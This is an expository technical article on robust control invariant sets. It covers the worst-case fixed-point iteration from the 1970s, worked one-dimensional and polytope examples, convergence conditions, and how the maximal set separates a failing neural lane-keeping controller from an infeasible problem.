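# Robust control invariant sets for learned controllers: worst-case and non-adversarial formulations

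## The basic problem: keeping a controlled system within its limits

A robust control invariant set is a region of states from which some control action can always keep a system within its limits, whatever disturbance occurs within given bounds. Control engineers compute these sets to find where a machine can run safely indefinitely, and now also use them to supervise and test neural network controllers. Lane keeping is a common example. A neural network receives the car's position and heading many times a second and sets the steering angle. The car must stay in its lane even though neither the network nor its designers control how the road bends.

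Engineers have already put neural steering controllers on real vehicles. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes two usual ways to train one. The network either imitates recorded human driving or uses reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error against a numerical reward. According to the paper, such controllers have no intrinsic safety guarantee, are hard to interpret, and become brittle when the situation or the car differs from the training data. Engineers therefore need another way to establish whether the car will stay in its lane.

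### In the lane, but already lost

A car that is in its lane now may already be unable to stay there. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) models a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The lane is about 3.8 m wide and the car about 2 m wide, so the middle of the car may stray at most 0.9 m from the middle of the lane. If the car is 0.8 m off-centre and its nose is turned outward by 0.15 radians (just under 9 degrees, the largest angle the limits permit), it moves sideways at 20 × 0.15 = 3 m/s and passes the 0.9 m mark in less than 0.04 seconds. Full opposite steering, 0.26 radians, gives a sideways acceleration of roughly 15 m/s² in this model, which reduces the sideways speed by only about 0.5 m/s in that time. No steering command can therefore keep the car within its limits, even though it meets all of them at the start.

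Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, no matter what trajectory it follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his online planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. He also calculates how the region of such states grows with speed for a unit mass that moves along a line and can push or brake with a force of at most 1. From speed v, the mass needs at least v²/2 of distance to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the stretch in front of an obstacle from which a crash is certain. At zero speed, only the obstacle itself is out of bounds.

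This matters for judging controllers as well as for driving. Chou and colleagues point out that anyone can make an autonomous car fail the requirement "do not crash" by having a very slow car cut in just ahead of it. Such a crash is weak evidence of a bad controller, since no other controller would have done better.

### Vocabulary

The *state*, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the system now and that a model uses to predict what comes next. For the car of Chou and colleagues, it has four entries: sideways offset from the lane centre, sideways velocity, heading angle relative to the road, and turning rate. Slower and simpler models can use fewer entries. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) uses two for a 5 m car at 6 m/s, its sideways displacement and the displacement one car length further along.

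The controller chooses the *input*, u, which here is the steering angle. The *disturbance*, d, is a quantity that neither the designer nor the controller chooses. In the lane-keeping model, it is the turning rate needed to follow the road, which equals the car's speed divided by the radius of the bend. At 20 m/s, a bend with a 400 m radius requires 0.05 radians per second. Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, give the wind on a turbine as another example. The disturbance can also include errors in the model. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, group these errors with outside disturbances, which is convenient when engineers have estimated the model from data and know it is somewhat wrong.

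The disturbance always lies in a known bounded set D. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that this bound and the modelling assumptions together define the operating conditions for which a guarantee is meant to hold. If the road contains a bend sharper than anything in D, the guarantee does not apply, however careful the computation.

The *constraint set* contains the states and inputs that the designer allows. Liu and Ozay write it as a set of pairs (x, u), because a state can be acceptable while the input it requires is not. For the car at 20 m/s, the limits are 0.9 m of offset, 1 m/s of sideways velocity, 0.15 radians of heading error, 0.27 radians per second of turning rate and 0.26 radians of steering either way. Chou and colleagues treat leaving the lane as the serious violation. They bound the other three state variables mostly for the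 passengers' comfort and because their model holds only for gentle motion. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2025) instead requires the car's whole rectangular body, not just its middle, to stay between the lane boundaries.

A *feedback controller*, or policy, is a rule that turns the current state into an input. A *learned controller* is fitted to data, rewards or another controller's actions, and is usually a neural network. In their overview of the field, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the system as "none intrinsic". In the same overview, the guarantees are somewhat better for a network that imitates a trustworthy controller, because engineers can leave safety margins to absorb the imitation error.

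Schoellig and colleagues also state the lane problem in general terms, noting that meeting the constraints at one instant does not guarantee meeting them later. A designer therefore needs a smaller set of states within which some choice of inputs can keep the system forever. This is the idea behind the robust control invariant set, whose formal definition dates back to the 1970s.

### Forward and backward reachability

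Reachability analysis can run in two directions. Forward reachability starts from the states a system may begin in and follows them through time to find where a given controller can take it. *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (Quan, Kim and Chung, 2023) applies this to a recurrent neural network, a network with an internal memory, that steers a car along its lane. The paper computes an outer bound on the states the car can reach and tests the result numerically on road curvatures absent from the training data. If such a bound fits inside the lane, the controller is safe under the stated assumptions. If it doesn't fit, the cause is unclear. The controller may be poor, the bound may be loose, or there may be starting states from which no controller could keep the car in its lane.

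Backward reachability analysis starts from the unsafe states and works back in time to find the states from which some controller can still avoid them. In his lecture slides, Mitchell (2007) divides states into those doomed to become unsafe and those that are safe given an appropriate control strategy. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) calls the doomed states, which cannot avoid the unsafe region whatever the input, the minimal backward reachable set. Definitions vary between papers, so readers have to check them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses "backward reachable set" for the states that one particular neural controller steers into the target, whereas earlier work used it for the states that any admissible input could steer there.

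Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* proves that forward and backward calculations both work when the aim is to show safety against every possible input, or when there is no input. But when the aim is to show that some safe input exists, only a backward calculation that covers all times up to the horizon always gives the right answer.

In his example, a point moves to the right at one unit per second, and the controller can move it up or down at no more than one unit per second. An obstacle occupies horizontal positions 5 to 7 and extends 4 units above and below the centre line. The point starts between horizontal positions 0 and 2, within 2 units of the centre line. If it starts at position 2 on the centre line, it reaches the obstacle after three seconds. By then it has moved at most 3 units up or down, so it hits the obstacle. The backward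 calculation finds this starting state and reports the system as unsafe.

The forward counterpart contains the places that, whichever input the controller picks, the system reaches from somewhere in the starting region. Different inputs shift the starting region up or down, so the part common to all the shifted regions shrinks until it vanishes at position 4. The forward region therefore never touches the obstacle, and the system looks safe when it is not. The opposite error occurs if the starting region extends 4 units up and down and the obstacle only 2. The system can then avoid the obstacle from every starting point, yet the forward region overlaps it. Mitchell traces the failure to the order of the choices. The forward construction fixes the input before looking for a starting state, while a real controller picks its input after the starting state is known.

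### A one-line system

A system with a single number for each of state, input and disturbance is enough to show most of the difficulties:

next x = 2x + u + d, with |x| ≤ 2, |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.3.

*On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021) gives a more general version of this system, with an arbitrary growth factor and arbitrary bounds. Here, with no input and no disturbance, x doubles at every time step, so any offset from zero grows until something counters it. The largest control input is about three times the largest disturbance, but the growth from doubling can exceed both.

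The state x = 1.5 lies well inside the limit of 2, but no input can keep the system within the limit from there. Even with the strongest downward input, u = −1, and the most favorable disturbance, d = −0.3, the next state is 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 0.3 = 1.7. A supervisor that looked only one step ahead would find no violation. But the best possible value one step later is 2 × 1.7 − 1 − 0.3 = 2.1, which is outside the limit, and the next two are 2.9 and 4.5. A weaker input or a less favorable disturbance makes each of these numbers larger. By symmetry, the system cannot be kept within its limits from x = −1.5 either.

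From x = 0.35, by contrast, the input u = −0.7 cancels the doubled state, so the next x equals d, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3. From any state in that range, the controller can cancel the doubled state again with an input of magnitude at most 0.6, and it can repeat this indefinitely without information about future disturbances.

### Before or after, hostile or not

The states 1.5 and 0.35 are clear cases, but the outcome from x = 1 depends on d. The best available input there is u = −1, which keeps the state at exactly 1 for as long as the disturbance is zero. If the disturbance is 0.3 at every step, the state goes to 1.3, then 1.9, then 3.1, and no available input can prevent this. Knowing the disturbances in advance would not help the controller, because the input is already at its limit.

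At other states, knowing the disturbance in advance does help. At x = 0.35, a controller that must act before it receives d can aim for zero but may miss by up to 0.3. A controller that receives d first can reach zero exactly by choosing u = −0.7 − d, which stays within the input limit for every d in D. Control theorists call such advance knowledge preview. Ordinary feedback, as Liu and Ozay (2021) describe it, relies on the current state or on past disturbances. A car with a forward camera can do better because it can measure one disturbance, road curvature, ahead of time, as *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) assumes for lane keeping.

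Calling a disturbance hostile means that the designer guards against every sequence of disturbances that D permits, including the one a well-informed opponent would pick. In most applications, such as a car disturbed by the road, there is no opponent. Occasionally the opponent is real. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) cites work on attackers who push a controller past its limits with arbitrarily small disturbances if they choose the sequence well.

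Which states count as safe therefore depends on the car, the lane, whether the controller acts before or after it learns the disturbance, and whether the disturbance is chosen to defeat the controller. The classical theory assumes the harder case for both of the last two, so the controller acts first and the disturbance can then be the worst one in D.

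## The 1970s: the worst-case definition and the fixed-point iteration

Two papers from the early 1970s turned this worst-case assumption into a calculation. Engineers at the time usually modelled disturbances as random variables with known statistics and looked for controllers that did well on average. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, assumed only that each disturbance lies in a known bounded set, and sought a controller that meets its objective under the worst combination of disturbances in that set. This approach suits problems where a tolerance must hold with certainty, or where engineers know the range of a disturbance better than its probabilities. The paper mentions chemical process control and spacecraft re-entry.

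### Working backward from a target

Bertsekas and Rhodes posed two problems over a fixed number of steps. In the target set problem, the controller must bring the state into a given region at the final step. In the target tube problem, it must keep the state inside an allowed region at every step, and the region may change between steps. Keeping a car in its lane for the next ten seconds is a target tube problem in which the region stays the same.

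The paper casts the disturbance as the choice of an opponent called Nature. Nature picks the starting state, the controller picks an input, Nature picks a disturbance, and they continue in turn, each knowing every earlier choice. The controller therefore moves before each disturbance. (For pursuit and evasion, the paper also reverses the order of the moves, which in general changes the result.)

The solution starts from the last region and works backward. Each backward step consists of three operations. Here they are for the one-line system, next x = 2x + u + d, with |x| ≤ 2 as the region to stay in:

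1. Shrink the target to leave room for the disturbance. Since d can add or subtract 0.3, the controller has to bring 2x + u between −1.7 and 1.7.
2. Find the states from which some input reaches the shrunken target. The input can contribute 1 in either direction, so 2x can lie anywhere between −2.7 and 2.7, and x between −1.35 and 1.35.
3. Discard any of these states that violate the limits in force one step earlier. Here there are none, because 1.35 is less than 2.

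The controller can therefore guarantee one more step within the limits exactly when |x| ≤ 1.35. Repeating the three operations gives the states from which it can guarantee two steps, then three, and so on. Bertsekas and Rhodes proved that being in the computed set is necessary and sufficient for the controller to keep the rest of the trajectory in the tube under every allowed sequence of disturbances. If the state is outside the set, some sequence forces the trajectory out, whatever the controller does.

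This equivalence requires exact measurement of the state. For noisy measurements, the paper surrounds each state estimate with an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the true state, then shrinks every region by the size of that ellipsoid. The condition is then sufficient but not necessary, because the ellipsoid is generally larger than the set of states consistent with the measurements. The method can therefore reject a starting state that a better controller could handle. A controller that has to estimate the car's position from camera images falls under this harder, noisy case.

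### From a fixed number of steps to forever

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the problem to an infinite horizon. He asked when feedback can keep the state of an uncertain system in a given region at all times, for every disturbance within the bounds.

He called a region *infinitely reachable* if the controller can do this from at least one starting state in the region, and *strongly reachable* if it can do so from every one. In the one-line system, the interval from −2 to 2 is infinitely reachable because the controller can keep the state within limits forever when it starts at 0.35. The interval is not strongly reachable, because the controller cannot do this when the state starts at 1.5.

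Bertsekas proved that a region is infinitely reachable exactly when it contains a strongly reachable set. He also proved that the largest such set consists of all the starting states from which a controller can succeed. If a controller can succeed from x, it must also be able to succeed from every state that the disturbance d could lead to after one step, since otherwise the worst-case disturbances would cause a violation. All of those next states therefore belong to the same set, so the controller can keep the system in it forever.

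He further showed that if a control law that changes over time can keep the state in the region, so can one that depends only on the current state. By the same reasoning, memory does not allow a recurrent network, such as the lane-keeping controller that Quan, Kim and Chung verified, to keep the state in the region from any additional starting states, as long as the network measures the full state exactly and its model is correct. Memory can still help when measurements are noisy or incomplete.

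Bertsekas acknowledged that stating the goal as a region has a drawback, because every deviation inside the region counts as equally acceptable. A car that hugs the lane boundary does as well as one that stays in the middle. But the solution yields a collection of control laws, so a designer can choose one with other good properties, such as smoothness or a tendency to return to the middle.

### The definition

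Control theorists now call a strongly reachable set a robust control invariant set, or RCIS. Names for the largest one vary, and Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, list "infinite reachable set" and "discriminating kernel" among them. Writing f(x, u, d) for the next state, Liu and Ozay define an RCIS as a set C with this property:

*For every* x in C, *there is* an input u, with (x, u) in the constraint set, such that *for every* d in D, the next state f(x, u, d) is in C.

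The input is quantified after the state and before the disturbance, so it can depend on the state, but at each state a single input must work for every d in D. Swapping the last two quantifiers would let the controller choose the input knowing d, and would generally admit more states.

The definition covers only one step, but it guarantees safety forever because the next state is also in C, where a suitable input again exists, and the same holds at every later step. Conversely, if some controller keeps the system safe forever from a given state, that state belongs to an invariant set. Kerrigan's *Robust constraint satisfaction* describes set invariance as fundamental to control under constraints because a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if it starts in an invariant set.

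In the one-line system, the interval from −0.3 to 0.3 is an RCIS because the controller can always cancel the doubled state there. The interval from 0.1 to 0.7 is also an RCIS. There the controller can apply u = 0.4 − 2x, which ranges from −1 to 0.2, so the next state is 0.4 plus the disturbance and stays between 0.1 and 0.7.

The union of these two intervals is also an RCIS. A state in the union belongs to at least one of the intervals, and an input that keeps the next state in that interval also keeps it in the union. The same argument applies to any number of RCISs, so the union of all of them is an RCIS that contains every other. A maximal RCIS therefore always exists, although it may be empty.

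The intersection of two RCISs, however, need not be an RCIS. The two intervals overlap between 0.1 and 0.3, but at x = 0.2, staying in the lower interval requires u = −0.4 and staying in the upper one requires u = 0, so no single input keeps the state in both. The overlap is also only 0.2 wide, whereas the disturbance alone spreads the next state over a width of 0.6.

### The iteration and why it works

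The predecessor set Pre(S) contains the allowed states from which some allowed input forces the next state into S for every d in D. A set C is an RCIS exactly when every state of C is in Pre(C).

To find the maximal RCIS, start with all the states that satisfy the constraints and repeatedly remove those from which the controller cannot guarantee to remain in the current set:

S₀ = the constraint set

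Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Pre(Sₖ)

The symbol ∩ means the states common to both sets. Sₖ contains exactly the states from which the controller can guarantee staying within the limits for k more steps. Rungger and Tabuada write the iteration with S₀ in place of Sₖ before the ∩. This produces the same sets because each predecessor set lies inside the previous one.

The proof uses the fact that Pre preserves inclusion. If S lies inside T, any input that forces the next state into S also forces it into T, so Pre(S) lies inside Pre(T). The sets Sₖ never grow, because each step only removes states.

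Each Sₖ also contains every RCIS. Let C be an RCIS. It lies inside S₀ because all its states satisfy the constraints. Now suppose it lies inside Sₖ. Then Pre(C) lies inside Pre(Sₖ), and since C lies inside Pre(C), it also lies inside Pre(Sₖ). C therefore lies inside Sₖ₊₁ and, by induction, inside every set in the sequence.

If a step removes nothing, the calculation is finished. Every state of Sₖ is then in Pre(Sₖ), so Sₖ is an RCIS, and it is the maximal one because it contains every other RCIS. A *fixed point* of an operation is a set that the operation leaves unchanged. The fixed points of this iteration are exactly the RCISs inside the constraint set, and the maximal RCIS is the greatest of them.

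The method is still in use half a century later. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same proof for systems whose states are divided into a finite grid of cells. The iteration must stop on such a grid, because every step that changes the set removes at least one of finitely many cells, but it may go on forever when the states are continuous.

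### The one-line system, step by step

For the one-line system, every Sₖ is an interval centred on zero, so its half-width describes it completely. If the current half-width is s, the controller has to bring 2x + u within s − 0.3 of zero. The input can contribute up to 1, so the new half-width is (s − 0.3 + 1)/2, or (s + 0.7)/2. With disturbances of up to 0.6, the new half-width is (s + 0.4)/2, as long as s is at least 0.6.

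| Step k | Half-width, d up to 0.3 | Half-width, d up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.025 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.78125 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.740625 | empty |

In the middle column, the excess over 0.7 halves at each step, so the half-width after k steps is 0.7 + 1.3/2ᵏ, which approaches 0.7 but never reaches it. The limit, the interval from −0.7 to 0.7, is the maximal RCIS. At its upper end, x = 0.7, the input −1 brings 2x + u to 0.4, and the disturbance then leaves the next state between 0.1 and 0.7. When x is closer to zero, a range of inputs keeps the next state in the interval.

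None of the intervals in the column is an RCIS. From x = 0.8625, the edge of S₃, a constant disturbance of 0.3 moves the state to 1.025, 1.35, 2 and then 3.3, even with the best input, −1. Each of the first three moves takes the state to the edge of the previous, larger interval, and the fourth takes it outside the limits, so S₃ guarantees only three steps within them.

An engineer who stops the calculation early can therefore use Sₖ to show that a state is outside the maximal RCIS, but not that a state is inside it. For example, x = 0.8 is in S₃, but the same constant disturbance takes the system from there past its limit in four steps. Rungger and Tabuada note that, for linear systems, the iterates approximate the maximal RCIS from outside to any desired accuracy but do not in general yield a controller that keeps the system within its limits. Researchers later developed inner approximations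 that do.

With disturbances of up to 0.6, the iteration ends in an empty set. After four iterations the half-width is 0.5, so the interval is 1 unit wide. The disturbance alone spreads the next state over 1.2 units, so no input can guarantee that the state lands in the interval, and the fifth set is empty. Disturbances can force a violation even from x = 0. Whatever the first input, a disturbance of 0.6 in the right direction leaves the state at least 0.6 from zero. Repeating that disturbance moves the state to at least 0.8, 1.2, 2 and 3.6 from zero over the next four steps, so the violation comes at the fifth step at the latest.

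In this case, the maximal RCIS for disturbances of up to b runs from −(1 − b) to 1 − b, provided this interval is at least as wide as the spread of the disturbance. That holds up to b = 0.5, where the set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. With any larger bound, the set is empty, even when the strongest input is still larger than the strongest disturbance. A designer who raises the bound slightly for extra caution can therefore lose a usable safe set.

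### When the iteration stops too high

The maximal RCIS always exists, but the iteration does not always converge to it. The intersection of the sets Sₖ contains the maximal RCIS, because every Sₖ does, but it can be strictly larger.

For example, suppose the input to the one-line system must be strictly less than 1 in magnitude, so that −0.999 is available but −1 is not. The half-widths are still 2, 1.35, 1.025 and so on, but every interval after the first excludes its endpoints. The intersection of these intervals runs from −0.7 to 0.7 and includes both endpoints.

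At x = 0.7, however, only u = −1 would guarantee that the next state stays in this set. Every available input is weaker, so a disturbance of 0.3 puts the next state above 0.7. If the disturbance stays at 0.3, the excess then at least doubles at every step, and the state eventually passes 2. By choosing an input close enough to −1, the controller can keep the state from passing 2 for any number of steps fixed in advance, but no available input guarantees this forever. The maximal RCIS is therefore the interval without its endpoints.

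Bertsekas constructed a more extreme example with one state variable and no disturbance. The controller cannot stay in the region forever from any starting state, yet the intersection of the iterates contains every number between −1 and 1. He interpreted the intersection as the set of states from which a controller can stay in the region for any finite number of steps, provided that it may use a different control law for each number of steps.

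He also found a condition that rules this out. Each step has a set of pairs (x, u) for which x is in the current set and u keeps the next state in that set for every disturbance. If these sets of pairs are nonempty and *compact* from some step onward, the intersection of the iterates is the maximal RCIS. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary. Under this condition, the maximal RCIS is also nonempty and compact, and the iterates converge to it in the sense that any open set containing it also contains all the iterates from some step onward.

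Bertsekas gave several cases in which the compactness requirement holds:

- The next state has the form f(x, u) + d, where f is continuous, the allowed states and the allowed inputs both form compact sets, and the input limits are the same in every state.
- The system is linear, the allowed states form a compact set, and the set of allowed inputs includes its boundary, even if it is unbounded.
- There are only finitely many allowed states and inputs. The iteration then also ends after finitely many steps.

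The one-line system with |u| ≤ 1 belongs to the first group. If an iterate is empty, as with disturbances of up to 0.6, the iteration can stop because the maximal robust control invariant set is also empty.

If x is in every Sₖ, then for each k some input forces the next state into Sₖ, but it might be a different input each time. Compactness guarantees that one input works for every k, because nested nonempty compact sets always have a point in common. At x = 0.7 in the original system, the suitable inputs run from −1 to −1 + 1.3/2ᵏ. This range shrinks as k grows but always includes −1, so u = −1 works for every k. If −1 is unavailable, the ranges are not compact, and although each still contains inputs, no input is in all of them.

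The difficulty arises only because the controller has a choice. In *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, Wang and Axehill (2026) prove that, for systems with no input left to choose, the intersection of the iterates is always the maximal set, even without compactness. A state is kept at step k if all its possible next states are in Sₖ. If this holds for every k, all its possible next states are in the intersection, and there is no need to find a single input that works for every k. They consider linear systems with uncertain coefficients, but this part of the argument does not use linearity.

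### A system that can be kept safe and a controller that fails

A robust positively invariant set is the counterpart of an RCIS for a system whose controller is already fixed. It is a set of allowed states that the system never leaves under that controller, whatever disturbances from D occur. Its definition replaces "there is an input u" in the RCIS definition with "the input that this controller produces", and that input must be allowed.

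Every robust positively invariant set is also an RCIS, because the controller's output is an input that keeps the state in the set. The converse fails, as the controller u = −1.2x, clipped to [−1, 1], shows for the one-line system. When the input is not clipped, the next state is 0.8x + d, so the controller removes a fifth of any offset at each step.

From x = 0, a constant disturbance of 0.3 moves the state to 0.3, 0.54, 0.732, 0.886, 1.071, 1.442 and 2.185, so it leaves the limits at the seventh step. The same disturbance raises the state by at least 0.13 at every step from any x of zero or more, and a disturbance of −0.3 lowers it by at least as much from any negative x, so every starting state can be driven out of the limits. This controller therefore has no nonempty robust positively invariant set within the limits, even though the system has an RCIS from −0.7 to 0.7.

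Many reasonable tests would miss the fault. Without disturbances, the controller returns the state to zero from every start with |x| < 1. If the disturbance alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, the state settles into swinging between only about −0.17 and 0.17. A calculation that omits the input limit shows the state staying within 1.5 forever. The fault appears when the disturbance pushes in one direction for several steps, as happens to a car on a long bend.

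A criterion from Wang and Axehill explains the failure without a simulation. For a stable linear system and a constraint set that includes its boundary, they prove that a nonempty robust positively invariant set exists exactly when the constraint set contains every state that disturbances can produce in the long run. With next x = 0.8x + d, these states extend to 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5 on either side of zero, but u = −1.2x respects the input limit only up to |x| = 0.83. The disturbance can push the state beyond that point, where the input can no longer grow to counter the doubling.

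With smaller disturbances, of at most 0.1, the maximal RCIS runs from −0.9 to 0.9, and the same controller, the clipped rule u = −1.2x, keeps the state in this set from any starting point in it.

For a learned controller, checking the network is a separate calculation from computing the maximal RCIS, which determines whether any controller can keep the system within its limits. If a starting state is outside the maximal RCIS, retraining cannot give the network a guarantee from there, so the engineer has to change the car, the speed or the limits, or justify a smaller disturbance set. If the starting state is inside it and the network still fails, the fault is in the network, because some other controller would have succeeded. When a forward reachability bound does not fit inside the lane, the maximal RCIS therefore shows whether the network is at fault or no controller could guarantee staying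 within the limits, provided that the failure is real and not caused by a loose bound.

Knowing the maximal RCIS does not certify any particular network. To certify one, an engineer needs a robust positively invariant set for the system under that network's control, or an equivalent proof.

### Why one set describes every safe controller

The maximal RCIS also determines what a safe controller may do in each state. According to Liu and Ozay, the set contains every starting state from which some safe controller exists. They also state that a controller starting in the set is safe if and only if, at every state it can reach from there, it picks an allowed input that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance.

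The condition is sufficient because the state never leaves the set, and every state in the set satisfies the constraints. To see that it is also necessary, suppose that at some state it can reach, the controller picks an input for which some disturbance leads outside the set. No controller can guarantee safety from a state outside the maximal RCIS, since otherwise that state would belong to it, so this controller is not safe. The condition covers only the states that the controller can reach, so a network may be safe from the chosen start even if it would produce a dangerous output at a state that never arises from that start.

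Rungger and Tabuada express the same fact as a map that assigns to each state all the inputs that keep the next state in the maximal RCIS. Every controller that enforces the constraints picks its inputs from this map. In the one-line system, the map contains the inputs between −1 and 1 that bring 2x + u between −0.4 and 0.4:

| State x | Safe inputs | Output of u = −1.2x | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
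| 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| 0.3 | −1 to −0.2 | −0.36 | yes |
| 0.54 | −1 to −0.68 | −0.648 | no |
| 0.7 | −1 only | −0.84 | no |

Near the middle of the set, a controller can choose among many inputs and so can favor comfort or efficiency, but at the edge only full input keeps the state inside the set.

The table also shows where the failing controller makes its mistake on the way from 0 to 2.185. Its inputs at 0 and 0.3 are safe, but at 0.54 it applies −0.648 when it needs −0.68 or lower. The disturbance then carries the state to 0.732, outside the maximal RCIS. From there, even full opposite input cannot prevent a constant disturbance of 0.3 from causing a violation, which occurs four steps later.

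Within the maximal RCIS, the rule u = −1.2x is too weak only where |x| exceeds 0.5, and a somewhat stronger rule works throughout the set. Bertsekas proved a general result of this kind for linear systems that feedback can stabilise. If the input limits are large enough relative to the disturbances, a fixed linear control law can keep the state inside an ellipsoid forever, and he gave a recursive procedure for computing both the ellipsoid and the law. In one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval. For the one-line system, replacing 1.2 with any multiplier between about 1.43 and 3.33, with the same clipping, keeps the state between −0.7 and 0.7 forever.

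## The 1990s to 2026: computing the set and stopping after finitely many steps

In the one-line system, each iterate is described by a single number, and one line of arithmetic gives the next. With several state variables, each iterate is a region in several dimensions. For linear systems, engineers usually work with *polytopes*, which are bounded regions given by a finite list of linear inequalities, such as an interval in one dimension or a triangle in two. If the allowed states, inputs and disturbances of a linear system all form polytopes, every nonempty iterate is a polytope too, and a computer can work directly on the inequalities.

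Two difficulties remain. The list of inequalities can become very long, and the iteration may never stop.

### One predecessor step with polytopes

Rungger and Tabuada work through an example with two state variables, one input and one disturbance:

next x₁ = x₂ + d

next x₂ = x₁ + x₂ + u + d

Here |u| ≤ 100 and |d| ≤ 1. The allowed states form a triangle given by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, x₂ − 3x₁ ≤ −50 and x₂ ≥ 26. Computing the predecessor set of this triangle takes three operations.

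1. Shrink the triangle to leave room for the disturbance. The result, called the *Pontryagin difference*, contains the points that stay in the triangle whichever d is added to them. The disturbance can raise x₁ + x₂ by up to 2, so the limit of 100 becomes 98. It can also raise x₂ − 3x₁ by up to 2, so −50 becomes −52. It can lower x₂ by up to 1, so 26 becomes 27.
2. Require the next state, before the disturbance, to lie in the shrunken triangle. Substituting the dynamics gives inequalities in the state and the input together: x₁ + 2x₂ + u ≤ 98, x₁ − 2x₂ + u ≤ −52 and x₁ + x₂ + u ≥ 27, along with −100 ≤ u ≤ 100.
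3. Project out the input, which means finding the states for which some u satisfies all these inequalities. Each inequality puts either a lower or an upper bound on u, and a suitable u exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound. There are two lower bounds and three upper bounds, so there are six pairs to compare.

One pair requires 27 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ −52 − x₁ + 2x₂, which simplifies to x₂ ≥ 26⅓. The other five conditions hold everywhere in the triangle, so the first iteration only raises the bottom edge from x₂ = 26 to x₂ = 26⅓.

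The same method works for any linear system whose next state is Ax + Bu + d, where A and B are matrices. If the target is the set of states with Hx ≤ h, the second operation gives the condition H(Ax + Bu) ≤ h′. Each entry of h′ is the corresponding entry of h minus the most that a disturbance can add to that row.

### Why projection is the expensive part

Shrinking a polytope requires solving only one small optimization problem per inequality, and it does not add any inequalities. Substituting the dynamics is just matrix multiplication.

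Projection can greatly lengthen the list of inequalities because it pairs every lower bound on the input with every upper bound. With 50 of each, eliminating one input produces 2,500 inequalities. If half of those are lower bounds on a second input and half are upper bounds, eliminating that input produces about 1.56 million. Most of them are usually redundant, as five of the six were above, but finding the redundant ones requires solving more optimization problems. Other projection algorithms avoid generating every pair, but the list is still long when the projected polytope has many faces.

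More state variables make this worse because regions in more dimensions generally need more faces, and each iteration starts with the faces left by the previous one. Rungger and Tabuada report that, in the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of iterations.

The number of inequalities can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Rungger and Tabuada did not see this in their larger test, a rotorcraft with four state variables (two for position and two for velocity) whose controller sets the acceleration. The rotorcraft has to avoid up to ten rectangular obstacles, under disturbances of up to 20% of the largest acceleration the controller can command. The region outside the obstacles is not a single polytope, so the program has to handle unions of polytopes. With five obstacles and 10% disturbances, the program met its stopping test at the third iteration.

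### When the iteration stops by itself

The maximal RCIS is *finitely determined* if some step of the iteration removes nothing, which means the iteration reaches the exact set after finitely many steps. This never happens in the triangle example, where the bottom edge moves from 26 to 26.333, 26.444 and 26.481, covering two thirds of the remaining distance to 26.5 at each step. The one-line system behaves the same way.

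Rungger and Tabuada describe one class of systems for which the iteration does stop. These systems have no disturbance and are *controllable* (suitable inputs can steer them from any state to any other), and their constraints form finitely many boxes when the system is written in Brunovsky normal form. In that form, the input sets the last variable in a chain, and every other variable takes its neighbor's value at the next step. The sets computed by the iteration are therefore still made of boxes, which can be cut up in only finitely many ways.

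The one-line system falls outside this class even if d is always zero. Its Brunovsky form is next x = v, with the new input v = 2x + u. The limit |u| ≤ 1 becomes |v − 2x| ≤ 1, which is a slanted strip in the plane of x and v, not a box. The half-widths are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it.

An engineer who needs a certified set therefore has to change the iteration so that it ends with an invariant set that is not quite maximal.

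### Asking for more than is needed

One way is to require the set to be *contractive*. A set S is contractive with factor λ, a number below 1, if from every state in S some input guarantees that the next state lies in λS, which is S scaled down towards the origin. Rungger and Tabuada trace the use of such sets in this iteration to Franco Blanchini's 1994 work. The modified iteration replaces Pre(Sₖ) with Pre(λSₖ).

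From any state in Sₖ₊₁, the controller can reach λSₖ. Once λSₖ fits inside Sₖ₊₁, the controller can therefore keep the state in Sₖ₊₁, which makes Sₖ₊₁ an RCIS. Blanchini's slightly stricter test requires λSₖ to fit inside a copy of Sₖ₊₁ scaled by a factor between λ and 1, so that the final set is itself contractive. The method is certain to stop if the constraint set contains a convex contractive set with the origin in its interior. The triangle example does not meet this condition as it stands, because the origin is outside the triangle.

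Rungger and Tabuada's own inner method computes each predecessor set with a fixed margin, as though the disturbance could push the state a further distance ρ in any direction. It stops when a step removes a layer no thicker than ρ. For convex sets, the margin makes up for that layer, so the last set is an RCIS for the real disturbance. The method does not rely on the origin, so it also works on the triangle.

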